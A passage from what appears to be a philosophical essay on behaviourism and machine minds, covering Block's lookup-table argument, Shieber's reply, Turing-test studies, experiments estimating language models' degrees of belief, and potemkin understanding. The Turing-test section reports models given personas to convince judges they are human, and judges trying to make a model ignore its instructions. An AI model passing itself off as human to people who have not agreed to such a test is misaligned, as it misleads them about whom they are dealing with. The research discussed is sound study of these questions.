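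| Strings of 1,000 words in Basic English, which has 850 words | About 10²'⁹⁰⁰ |
| Conversations of 100 meaningful sentences, each 20 words long (Block's rough guess) | About 10¹'⁵⁰⁰ |
| Particles in the observable universe | About 10⁸⁰ |

Block replied that his machine only has to be possible in the widest sense. Supervenient behaviourism covers all possible creatures, so a machine in a larger universe is a counterexample to it. Such a machine is also a counterexample to the claim of a behaviourist who compares it to "water is H₂O". If being intelligent and having the capacity to reply sensibly are the same property, nothing could have the capacity without being intelligent, whatever the laws of physics were.

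A behaviourist could retreat to the claim that, given the actual laws of nature, everything that can reply sensibly is intelligent. Block asked what would make this true. It is hardly a basic law of nature. More probably, intelligence requires some mechanism that also produces sensible replies. If so, it seems better to identify intelligence with the mechanism than with the replies.

The sizes in the table do support a weaker thesis, limited to systems that could actually exist. If no list long enough for good conversation would fit in the universe, then anything we ever meet that converses well can think. This assumes that using a list is the only way to converse well without thinking. Behaviour would then be a reliable sign of thought without being what thought is, which would be enough for many practical purposes but not for a behaviourist about mental facts.

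### Shieber's one-minute conversation

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) accepted that Block's machine is conceivable and that passing Turing's test therefore does not logically guarantee intelligence. But he argued that the size of the universe limits how large a machine can be, and that any machine of feasible size that passed would have to do something better than look up its replies.

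His argument begins with an inference from a sample. If someone throws a hundred darts at random at a board and 75 land on the red part, the red part is probably more than half of the board. Now suppose judges choose k conversations at random from all the possible ones, and a machine replies sensibly in more than three quarters of them. If it could really manage fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability of its doing so well would be less than

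e^(−k/16)

For 100 conversations the chance is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷. So a machine that passes enough tests can almost certainly handle at least half of all possible conversations, counting those that nobody ever tries.

A machine that works from a list must store a reply for every conversation it can handle, and the number of conversations grows exponentially with their length. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so each one roughly doubles the number of likely conversations. Shieber estimated very generously that the universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits. A list of that size would cover only about 670 characters, or 140 words, which people can speak in less than a minute. Even if the universe could store 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the list would cover only about 800 words. A machine that keeps going for longer must therefore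 have compressed its answers, using some method that produces many different replies from the same stored material.

The arithmetic holds up well, although only the judge's words should count, since a tree needs just one reply to each remark. If both parties talk equally, the conversation has to be about twice as long, which is still less than two minutes. Shieber also answered Block's suggestion that infinitely divisible matter might hold the whole list in a space the size of a head. According to current physics, a region can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely its matter divides.

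The assumption about sampling is weaker. Real judges do not choose at random from all possible conversations. Most say hello and ask about the weather, so a machine with good stock answers to common questions could do far better with them than in Shieber's calculation. Block had already suggested a hybrid machine, with a fairly small tree and a set of tricks like ELIZA's, which might do as well as a bored or distracted human. A judge who deliberately asked strange questions would be harder to satisfy.

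A program can also be compact without thinking. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other. It needs almost no storage, but its replies come from people who are thinking at that moment, so it has no capacity of its own. A harder case is Block's computer that calculates the path of every elementary particle in a person's body and moves a robot accordingly. It solves the same equations over and over, so longer conversations need not require exponentially more storage. Block suggested that it only works out what a thinking person would do, without thinking itself. This is much less obvious than it was for the list, and Shieber reports that Block later said the claim went too far.

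Shieber claimed only that Block's machine gives us no practical reason to doubt that whatever passes is intelligent, not that he had proved it. This seems right, and it is compatible with Block's conclusion about what intelligence is. Even Shieber's improved definition requires a machine to reply sensibly *without* an exponentially large store. Two machines could differ in this and still give all the same replies, so the definition is not purely behavioural. We also need to know some physics to infer from a conversation that a machine is not working from a list.

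### GPT-4.5 and the human witnesses

For decades no machine came close to passing the Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, tested language models in a three-party game. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The participants, 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people recruited through the website Prolific, played 1,023 games that counted.

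The researchers gave some models a detailed persona, an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, mostly writes fewer than five words at a time and does not pretend to know much. Other models received no persona, only background information and the instruction to convince the judge that they were human. The program also delayed each message to imitate reading and typing. ELIZA served as a check that the judges were paying attention, since judges who guessed at random would have chosen it half the time.

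| System | Judged human by students' games | Judged human in Prolific games | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

In both groups, judges took GPT-4.5 with the persona for the human significantly more often than they chose the actual human. ELIZA's low score makes it unlikely that the judges were guessing.

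The result is good evidence that GPT-4.5 could pass for a person in a short chat, but poor evidence about whether it thinks. The human witnesses lost nearly three quarters of their games against GPT-4.5 with the persona, and nobody would conclude that the humans were thinking less than the model. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Telling a model to use slang and leave out full stops presumably does not give it the ability to think. Block's definition allows for a prompt that improves performance without adding an ability, since a model may have a capacity that it uses only when asked.

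The judges also asked few questions that would expose a machine that answers from a list. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The median game contained eight messages. Judges did best when they said something strange or tried to make the model ignore its instructions, but few did either. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

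Later tests have had mixed results. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a similar game in Finnish in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the model to fail, because it had probably learned from much less Finnish than English. They asked the model to write its own instructions instead of writing a persona for it. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Judges who relied on colloquial language were wrong more often than right. The sample is small, so these figures are compatible with judges being right anywhere from about a third to about two thirds of the time.

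*Who are you?* describes an earlier game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players guessed correctly which it was in 68 per cent of all games and in 60 per cent of games against bots. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups and judged one another, and participants still sometimes mistook models for people.

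### A language model and its table

A language model calculates its replies instead of looking them up in a list, as Block's machine does. It turns the conversation so far into numbers and combines them with its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. The result is a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. The program selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model uses the same parameters for every conversation, and it can respond to sentences that nobody has written before.

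A rough calculation confirms that LLaMa-3.1-405B cannot be storing whole conversations. Its 405 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up about 6.5 trillion bits. By Shieber's reckoning, a list of that size would cover only about 43 characters from the judge, the length of "Hi, how are you? What did you do yesterday?" Models do memorise some passages from their training text, but they could not get through five minutes of conversation that way.

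Language models that pass the Turing test are not examples of Block's machine, and his claim about lists does not imply that they lack thought. But someone could in principle make a list from a language model. For every text short enough for the model to process, the list would record the probability the model gives each possible next word. A simple program that chose words according to these probabilities would have the same tendencies to reply as the model, so judges would take it for a human just as often.

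If Block is right, the program with the list does not think. If the language model does, then two systems with the same dispositions differ mentally, and supervenient behaviourism is false. If the language model does not think either, then a machine of feasible size can pass a five-minute Turing test without thinking. The test results do not help us decide between these possibilities, because the model and the list would produce the same results.

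To decide whether a language model thinks, we would have to know how it arrives at its replies and what kind of processing is enough for thought. Block said only that the processing needs a certain "richness", which might have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He wished he could say more but did not think he had to, since one can show that a definition of life is wrong by pointing out that it counts paper clips as alive, without having a better definition. His reply is fair as a criticism of behaviourism, but it leaves open whether a language model's processing is rich enough.

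## Beliefs inferred from a language model's answers

Suppose we give a language model the profile of a 70-year-old man with no high blood pressure, diabetes or heart disease, and it answers that his chance of chronic kidney disease is 10 per cent. We have to make two inferences to conclude that the model believes he is probably healthy.

We first infer the model's dispositions from its outputs. This is ordinary induction, like Shieber's inference from a sample of conversations to all the others, and it can go wrong. For example, the model may answer differently if someone rewords the question. The program also picks each word partly at random, so the same question may get two different answers. A disposition here is therefore a probability of answering in a certain way, and asking more questions gives a better estimate of that probability.

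We then infer a belief from the dispositions. Asking the model more questions does not help with this step, because we could know every answer it would ever give and still doubt that it has the belief. Whether the inference is good depends on what belief is.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls people "deflationists" if they think that no everyday mental description is true of language models, and "inflationists" if they think that at least some are. It discusses the common deflationist argument that language models' humanlike behaviour is not robust. This argument is mainly an objection to the first inference, and experiments can test whether the behaviour is robust.

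### Sixteen questions about each case

The economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder tested whether a model's answers hang together as the answers of a believer should. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 questions to nine language models about each of 500 cases in three domains:

- Kidney disease. The model read a real patient's profile from an American health survey. The unknown fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
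- Werewolf, a party game in which the players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves. The model read the transcript of a game as one innocent player saw it. The unknown fact was whether a certain other player was a werewolf.
- Social science. The model read a description of a survey experiment with two conditions. The unknown fact was whether the average result was higher in the first.

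Three of the questions asked how likely the unknown fact was. The model had to answer one with a number, another by choosing one of five ranges, and the third by choosing a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision. One was a simple question, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 specified four levels of caution in three ways.

| Say yes if the probability is at least | Equivalent bet | Equivalent costs |
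|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | Win 2 points or lose 1 | Missing a case is 2 times as bad as a false alarm |
| 20% | Win 4 points or lose 1 | 4 times as bad |
| 10% | Win 9 points or lose 1 | 9 times as bad |
| 5% | Win 19 points or lose 1 | 19 times as bad |

The three instructions in each row are equivalent for anyone who wants the best result on average. A bet that wins r points with probability p and otherwise loses 1 is worth taking when p × r is greater than 1 − p, or when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). Each question came in its own prompt with the whole profile or transcript, so the model could not make its answers consistent by looking back at earlier ones.

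### One hidden number

Smolin and Wilder assume that behind the 16 answers about each case there is a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. Each answer depends on z and on chance. Once z is fixed, the answers are independent of one another, so whatever makes them go together has to be contained in z. For a yes-or-no decision the formula is

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β × logit(z), where β > 0

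The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). The numbers α and β belong to the question, not to the case, and the researchers estimated them from the data. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −α/β, and the value of z at which this happens is the question's threshold. The size of β determines how sharply the answers change around it. For a threshold of 20 per cent, the formula gives these chances of a yes:

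| | z = 10% | z = 20% | z = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 40% | 50% | 67% |
| β = 2 | 16% | 50% | 94% |
| β = 10 | Less than 0.1% | 50% | More than 99.9% |

The choices alone would not fix the scale of z, because doubling every logit(z) and halving every β would predict exactly the same decisions. The researchers therefore set the scale using the model's own numerical estimates, which they assumed vary but equal z on average.

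The condition that β is greater than 0 is called monotonicity. It means that a higher z always makes a yes more likely, as a stronger belief that the patient is ill should make someone readier to screen him. Without some such condition, the experiment would prove nothing, because a single number can record any behaviour. One could write the 13 decisions as ones and zeros after a decimal point, giving each of the 2¹³ = 8,192 possible patterns its own number, so even a system that answered at random would have a hidden number "behind" its answers. But if each answer can only change from no to yes as z rises, 13 questions with fixed thresholds allow only 14 patterns, apart from chance variation. A model that screened a patient under the 33 per cent rule but not under the 5 per cent rule would fit none of them, unless it regularly confused the two rules.

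The researchers also tried giving each case two hidden numbers and letting the chance of a yes rise with z along a more flexible curve. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions.

### Predicting some answers from others

Smolin and Wilder set aside a fifth of the cases, about 100 in each domain, for testing. For each of these, they estimated z from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions alone and used it to predict the likelihood answers. Their main measure is how often the predictions correctly rank two cases in which the model's actual answers differed. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

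The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variance in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Their chance of answering yes rose only weakly with z, whereas the strongest models came close to switching from no to yes at a threshold value of z. The researchers kept only cases in which they could read all 16 answers, which left 63 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. If a model gives badly formatted answers mainly when it is confused, excluding those cases inflates the weaker models' scores.

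So far the formula had already been fitted to questions of the same kind. For a harder test, the researchers put the threshold named or implied in the instructions, τ, into the formula:

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Now α and β are the same for all three ways of asking. The researchers fitted the formula to two ways of asking and predicted answers to the third, then fitted it to two domains and predicted answers in the third, and finally left out a way of asking and a domain together. For the most capable models, the ranking score stayed close to 1 and the predictions accounted for about 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. An observer who had studied only how such a model decides about patients and survey experiments could predict how it would bet on whether a player is a werewolf, given some of its other decisions about that player. The predictions were considerably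 less accurate for weaker models.

Weaker models also reacted to the wording. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent rule, perhaps, as the researchers note, because of something like an aversion to risk. Such differences make beliefs hard to infer, since Anna and Ben's identical bets could come from different beliefs combined with different values. The researchers deal with this by telling the model what each result is worth, which works only as far as the model follows the instruction. They can check this by comparing the model's estimated thresholds with the instructed ones. Of the three models they compared in detail, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest.

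### No answer defines the number

No single one of the 16 answers defines the belief. A model might put a patient's risk at 10 per cent and still take a bet that is worth taking only above 20 per cent, and the formula would treat this as chance variation in one answer or both. But the 16 answers together fix the estimate of z within fairly narrow limits, so someone can infer a belief from behaviour without translating "believes" into behavioural terms. Chisholm found that each attempt to define a belief by one kind of behaviour needed a further mental condition. The experiment does not need such a definition, because it estimates the belief from many kinds of behaviour together, much as the representation theorems of Ramsey and Savage derive beliefs and desires from a whole set of preferences.

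Carnap's two tests for anger implied a prediction about shouting and pulse rates that did not use the word "angry". Similarly, if we leave out z, the 16 questions still give us a prediction about which answers go together. That prediction could have been false, and it held only loosely for the weakest models.

For the best models, a single numerical estimate of how likely something is provided over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. The estimate is good evidence because the other answers support it, but this does not show that the model is sincere. A model that consistently pretended to think a healthy patient was ill would produce a high z, which would then measure the pretence.

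The method does not describe behaviour in purely physical terms either. The calculation requires only the option the program printed, but the researchers had to understand the questions to decide which option counts as a yes. They also relied on the English meaning of the prompts to say that z is a belief *about kidney disease*. Quine's linguist would not have been entitled, at the start, to assume which answer counts as a yes or what the prompts mean.

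### Sixteen doctors

Ontological behaviourists, functionalists and sceptics can all accept every result in the experiment. The behaviourist can say that z summarises some of the model's dispositions, and that the belief consists in such dispositions. The functionalist can say that z is evidence of an inner state that causes all the answers, as one infection causes both a cough and a fever. The sceptic can say that z is a useful statistic and that the model believes nothing.

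The results do not establish the functionalist's explanation, though it is a natural one. Suppose 16 doctors with the same training read the man's profile separately and each answers one question. Their answers will also be consistent with one another, because they all respond to the same facts about him, although no single state of one person's mind produced them. The language model may likewise use the profile to work out each answer from scratch.

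One of Smolin and Wilder's checks does count against a less uniform group of doctors, in which each had noticed something different. With such a group, we would learn more about whether the man was really ill from a doctor's decision than from z. For the most capable models, the researchers found very little extra information of this kind.

The sceptic can point to a much simpler system, such as a short program that adds up points for age, blood pressure and diabetes, turns the total into a probability and compares it with whatever threshold the question specifies. A single number for each patient would predict the program's decisions perfectly, but few people would say that it believes anything about the patient. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept their results and "deny that they are properly evidence for LLMs holding a 'belief'". Block would object similarly, since a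 machine that looked up the language model's answers in a list would get the same z as the model in every case.

### What else belief may require

Theories of belief differ over what has to be added to a suitable pattern of answers.

| View of belief | What it requires besides suitable behavioural dispositions | Must behavioural duplicates have the same beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological behaviourism | Nothing | Yes |
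| Interpretationism | A set of beliefs and desires that makes the system's actions rational and predicts them well enough | Yes, unless the view also compares this with other explanations of the system |
| Dispositionalism without experience | On some versions, dispositions to reason and pay attention in certain ways | Only if dispositions to behave settle the others |
| Dispositionalism with experience | Dispositions to have conscious experiences | No, unless experience is itself behavioural |
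| Representationalism | An inner representation with the right content and role | No |

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply most of these views to "language agents", programs that combine a language model with a stored record of observations, plans and goals. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what activities they would like and included their suggestions in its plans.

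The philosopher Robert Stalnaker holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. He explains desire in terms of belief in a similar way. His account is close to Braithwaite's, but he accepts that belief and desire have to be explained together. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the party planner has beliefs and desires on such a theory. They conclude that every viable version of interpretationism, and of dispositionalism that leaves out conscious experience, implies that language agents have beliefs and desires. They set behaviourism aside as unpopular, but note that it implies this too.

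The party planner in their example pursued a goal through a whole series of conversations, whereas the models in the other experiment only answered the 16 questions about rewards and costs that somebody had set for them. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, points out that people converse for reasons. We ask a question because we want to know something and think the other person may know it. If answering a question in the full sense requires a reason of this kind, an estimate of the model's degree of belief is only part of what we need to show that it answers in that sense.

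Dispositionalists who, like Schwitzgebel, count dispositions to conscious experience among those that make up belief will say that a system without such experience is at most a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs while being unsure whether they were conscious. We do seem likely to talk this way, but someone who agrees with Schwitzgebel might say that we would be assuming the aliens were conscious.

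Dispositionalists also have to say which dispositions belong to the same belief. Curry (2023), in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, argues that dispositionalism alone gives them no principled way to do this, so they have to adopt either interpretationism (which Curry calls interpretivism) or a theory such as psychofunctionalism, which leaves scientific psychology to discover the relevant inner states. The experiment with 16 questions suggests how the interpretationist option might work in practice, by grouping a decision about screening with a decision about a bet because one number predicts both.

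### How good does the interpretation have to be?

Interpretationism makes the experiment look most like direct evidence of belief. In Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's 2025 version, which Smolin and Wilder quote, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational predicts its actions sufficiently well. The experiment measures roughly this kind of predictive success, and monotonicity is a modest requirement of rationality. Interpretationists still have to say how good the predictions must be. A ranking score of 0.95 is presumably good enough, but there may be no definite answer for the models in the middle of the range.

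DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. The program that adds up risk points and a thermometer both seem to be examples. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Dennett and others reply that a system has beliefs only if attributing them explains it better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact does. This condition excludes the points program, since anyone who has seen the table of points can explain everything it does without mentioning belief.

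If interpretationists give this reply, however, their view may no longer be a form of behaviourism. Suppose that a short program and a huge neural network have exactly the same dispositions. The program is easy to explain without mentioning beliefs, but the network is not. If this is why only the network has beliefs, two behavioural duplicates differ mentally because of what is inside them. To keep supervenient behaviourism, an interpretationist would have to judge the explanations without looking at either mechanism, and therefore treat the program and the network alike.

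Someone who is unsure about interpretationism can still learn something from the experiment. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) considers a different kind of evidence. It argues that if the evidence would support the claim that language models have beliefs, assuming interpretationism is true, then anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident in that claim. For example, a person might think interpretationism 30 per cent likely to be true. If it is true, the experiment raises her confidence that the best models have beliefs from 50 to 90 per cent, and if it is false, the experiment makes no difference. Her overall confidence should rise by 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 percentage points.

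### Representation and truth

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite Schwitzgebel's estimate that most philosophers of mind are probably representationalists of some kind. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein accordingly look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. The experiment provides evidence only of the dispositions. To find internal representations, researchers have to examine the model's internal activity, for instance with probes trained to recognise what it represents as true.

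A representation may still not be a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that even if a model represents Paris as the capital of France, the representation is a belief only if it is subject to a standard of truth, so that it is defective if false. A man with healthy kidneys is mistaken if he believes they are failing, but not if he only imagines it. The paper therefore finds it too simple to argue that language models have beliefs because they know that Paris is the capital of France and knowledge is a kind of belief.

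A behaviourist could try to explain the difference between the men by what each would do. The one who believes it will look for evidence and change his mind if the tests are clear. Perhaps a language model that corrected its estimates in the same way would meet the standard too. The 16 questions do not test this because the profile never changes. An opponent can also say that a disposition to correct an answer does not make the answer wrong, just as a thermostat's disposition to turn off the heating does not make the warm room a mistake.

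### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers avoids this dispute by introducing the term *quasi-belief*. A system has a quasi-belief that something is so if its behaviour makes it interpretable as believing it. Interpretationists define belief this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for quasi-belief. In a passage quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), he says that most philosophers do not think such interpretability is enough for genuine belief.

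The second inference is then easy, because a system with the right dispositions has a quasi-belief by definition. Behavioural duplicates have the same quasi-beliefs as long as the interpretation depends only on behaviour. The definition cannot get the ordinary meaning of "quasi-belief" wrong, because the word has none. But it is not a translation into physical terms, since it contains the word "believing", and it does not help an ontological behaviourist, who wants to say what beliefs are.

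Chalmers admits that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has quasi-beliefs. Congdon thinks this makes the term less useful, because it also applies to ELIZA and leaves out whatever makes a modern language model seem so different. This objection is fair if we want to know what the model is like inside, but it matters less if we want to predict what the model will do. The experiment also shows that one system's quasi-beliefs can be far more coherent than another's.

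### Which entity has the belief?

Dispositions have to belong to something. A company may run thousands of copies of a model, each in many conversations at once, and it is not obvious which of these has a degree of belief about the 70-year-old man. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare the main candidates.

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The network's design and parameters, which all its conversations share | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
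| A physical instance | A piece of hardware running the model | It handles many conversations, and one conversation may move between machines |
| A virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware | A company may change the model halfway through |
| A thread | A series of instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the last | Different models may be responsible for different parts |
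| A persona | A stable character that the model adopts | It may be hard to say where one character ends and another begins |

The main experiment with 16 questions treats the model as the believer, since each answer came from a separate prompt. To find out whether separate conversations differ, Smolin and Wilder asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about 30 cases in each domain, without telling them to commit to a number. They saved five pieces of reasoning about each case and continued from each one five times, asking for a probability each time. This produced 750 estimates per model and domain. About half of the variation among the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning they continued from. That share would have been close to zero if the reasoning had made no difference.

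Half of the variation may not be much if the estimates for a case hardly vary, so the researchers also compared predictions. For each case, they took 20 pieces of reasoning and asked the model all 16 questions after each one. Answers given after one piece of reasoning predicted other answers after the same reasoning better, sometimes much better, than they predicted answers after different reasoning about the same case. But even predictions across different reasoning were usually better than chance. Conversations with the same model seem to start with similar degrees of belief, which then diverge.

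When a person reaches different conclusions on different days, we say that she has changed her mind. But a model can reach both conclusions at the same time in two conversations. If the beliefs belong to the model, it has two conflicting degrees of belief about the same patient, whereas if they belong to the conversations, each conversation has only one. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman look for entities whose behaviour can be predicted from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely, and they do not think the model as a whole is such an entity.

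Chalmers prefers threads, because a conversation seems to continue with the same partner even when the company changes the model. Beckmann and Butlin prefer virtual instances because of what happens inside the model. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, it may represent the last word of the second line before it begins that line. In one experiment, the model Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", and researchers found a representation of "rabbit" at the end of the first line that guided the words that followed. If a different model took over midway through the second line, it would receive the words written so far but not this representation, and it might finish the line differently. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a second mind would probably have taken over.

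A behaviourist could agree in this case, because the two models are disposed to write different lines. But if the second model would have continued exactly as the first would, whatever anyone said to it, then for the behaviourist the change makes no mental difference. On Beckmann and Butlin's account, one could still argue that one mind had replaced another, because the new model would build its own representations in a different internal code.

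Personas make it harder still to identify the believer. Congdon objects that if someone tells a model to play a villain, its quasi-beliefs change at once, although the model and the conversation stay the same. Beckmann and Butlin describe personas as stable patterns of dispositions that we can recognise when they recur and interpret as characters with fairly coherent beliefs and values. They think the believer could be a persona within one conversation or a persona across all of a model's conversations.

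An actor who plays a man convinced that the earth is flat does not believe it, and he will say so after the performance. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that a language model does not keep a separate opinion in this way when it plays a character. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity that marks whether a model represents a claim as true, and what it marks as true changes with the persona. If this result holds generally, we cannot assume that the model has a further opinion underneath the character's. Even the helpful assistant may be the character the model plays most often, rather than the model speaking for itself.

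## Understanding inferred from a language model's test results

A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands haikus may ask her to define one. If she answers that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables, he will probably assume that she can also recognise and write one, although he has seen her do neither. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines why this assumption is reasonable for people and whether it is also reasonable for language models.

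They think we can infer people's understanding from test results because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. A pupil who believes the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku she writes, so one good question can reveal her misunderstanding.

### When one question is enough

Mancoridis and colleagues treat an *interpretation* of a concept as a function f that gives each relevant text the value 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it does not. One interpretation, f*, is correct. A *keystone* is a smallest set S of texts such that, for any interpretation f that a person might have,

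if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who gets the keystone questions right must have understood the concept. Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways. Some think the middle line has eight syllables, and others think a haiku must rhyme.

| Poem | Correct answer | Believes in eight syllables | Believes in rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5, unrhymed | Haiku | Not a haiku | Not a haiku |
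| 5-7-5, rhymed | Haiku | Not a haiku | Haiku |
| 5-8-5, unrhymed | Not a haiku | Haiku | Not a haiku |
| 5-8-5, rhymed | Not a haiku | Haiku | Not a haiku |

Anyone who accepts the first poem makes neither mistake, so that one question is a keystone. But there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to answer yes or no about four poems. Eight of them get the first poem right, and seven of those eight get at least one other poem wrong. If a system might answer in any of the 16 ways, a correct first answer therefore doesn't rule out mistakes about the other poems.

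When a system answers the keystone questions correctly without having the correct interpretation, Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Potemkin is supposed to have built. They conclude that a test made for people is valid for language models if models can misunderstand things only in the ways people do.

Psychologists have a more general version of this worry. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that a test must be both reliable (its results are consistent) and valid (it measures what it is supposed to measure). A test can be reliable without being valid. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) considers a test calibrated on, for example, English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. A language model that takes it will get a score, but nobody has checked that this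 score predicts what the model will do. The trait being measured may not apply to language models, since psychologists developed the concept by studying creatures with bodies and social lives.

Language models sometimes fail where people would not. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) gave three leading models texts that repeated a short block up to a length of 1,000, with some symbols changed at random. The models copied the texts correctly less often as the number of exact repetitions rose, whereas people would presumably find the more repetitive texts easier. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) mentions that Qwen3.5, given a string of 300 identical characters to copy, produced 79,984. A person might lose count and stop at 280, but would be unlikely to go on to 80,000. Copying requires little understanding, but errors like these make it risky to assume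 that a model's mistakes about haikus will be ones a teacher would think of.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for such mistakes by asking language models to define concepts and then use them. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as the haiku, 9 ideas from game theory such as the Nash equilibrium, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models, all from 2024 or early 2025, defined each concept, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to judge whether examples were instances of the concept, write new instances under certain constraints, and edit examples so that they became or stopped being instances.

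The table shows how often each model was wrong about concepts it had defined correctly. For judging examples, the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1, but the table gives the rate before doubling.

| Model | Wrong when judging | Wrong when writing | Wrong when editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
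| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 28% | 40% | 40% |

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then recognised that they did not.

Results varied greatly between subjects. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every writing task in game theory, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none of the writing tasks on psychological biases. Some game theory tasks required a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player could do better without another doing worse. A model might understand Pareto optimality well and still fail such a task because it lost track of the numbers. The correct answers about biases are also less certain than those about rhyme, since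 they are the majority view of three psychologists who read posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, objects that students can memorise a definition for an exam without being able to apply it. If so, a definition is not a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by simulating larger keystones, which added several correct judgements about examples to the definition. Models that passed these did only modestly better on further questions. They also printed mistakes that they thought no one who understood the concept would make. But their argument depends on a difference between people's errors and models' errors, and they gave the tasks only to models. The critic still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did, which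 seems a reasonable guess.

A model that gets examples wrong might have a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, or no consistent idea at all. To find out which, the researchers asked nine models to produce instances and non-instances of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query to classify what it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 per cent of cases. Two reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, did so much less often. The rate was under 2 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini and about 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 had still misjudged 24 per cent of the examples in the main test, which suggests that its mistakes were fairly stable, or that it consistently disagreed with the people who labelled the examples.

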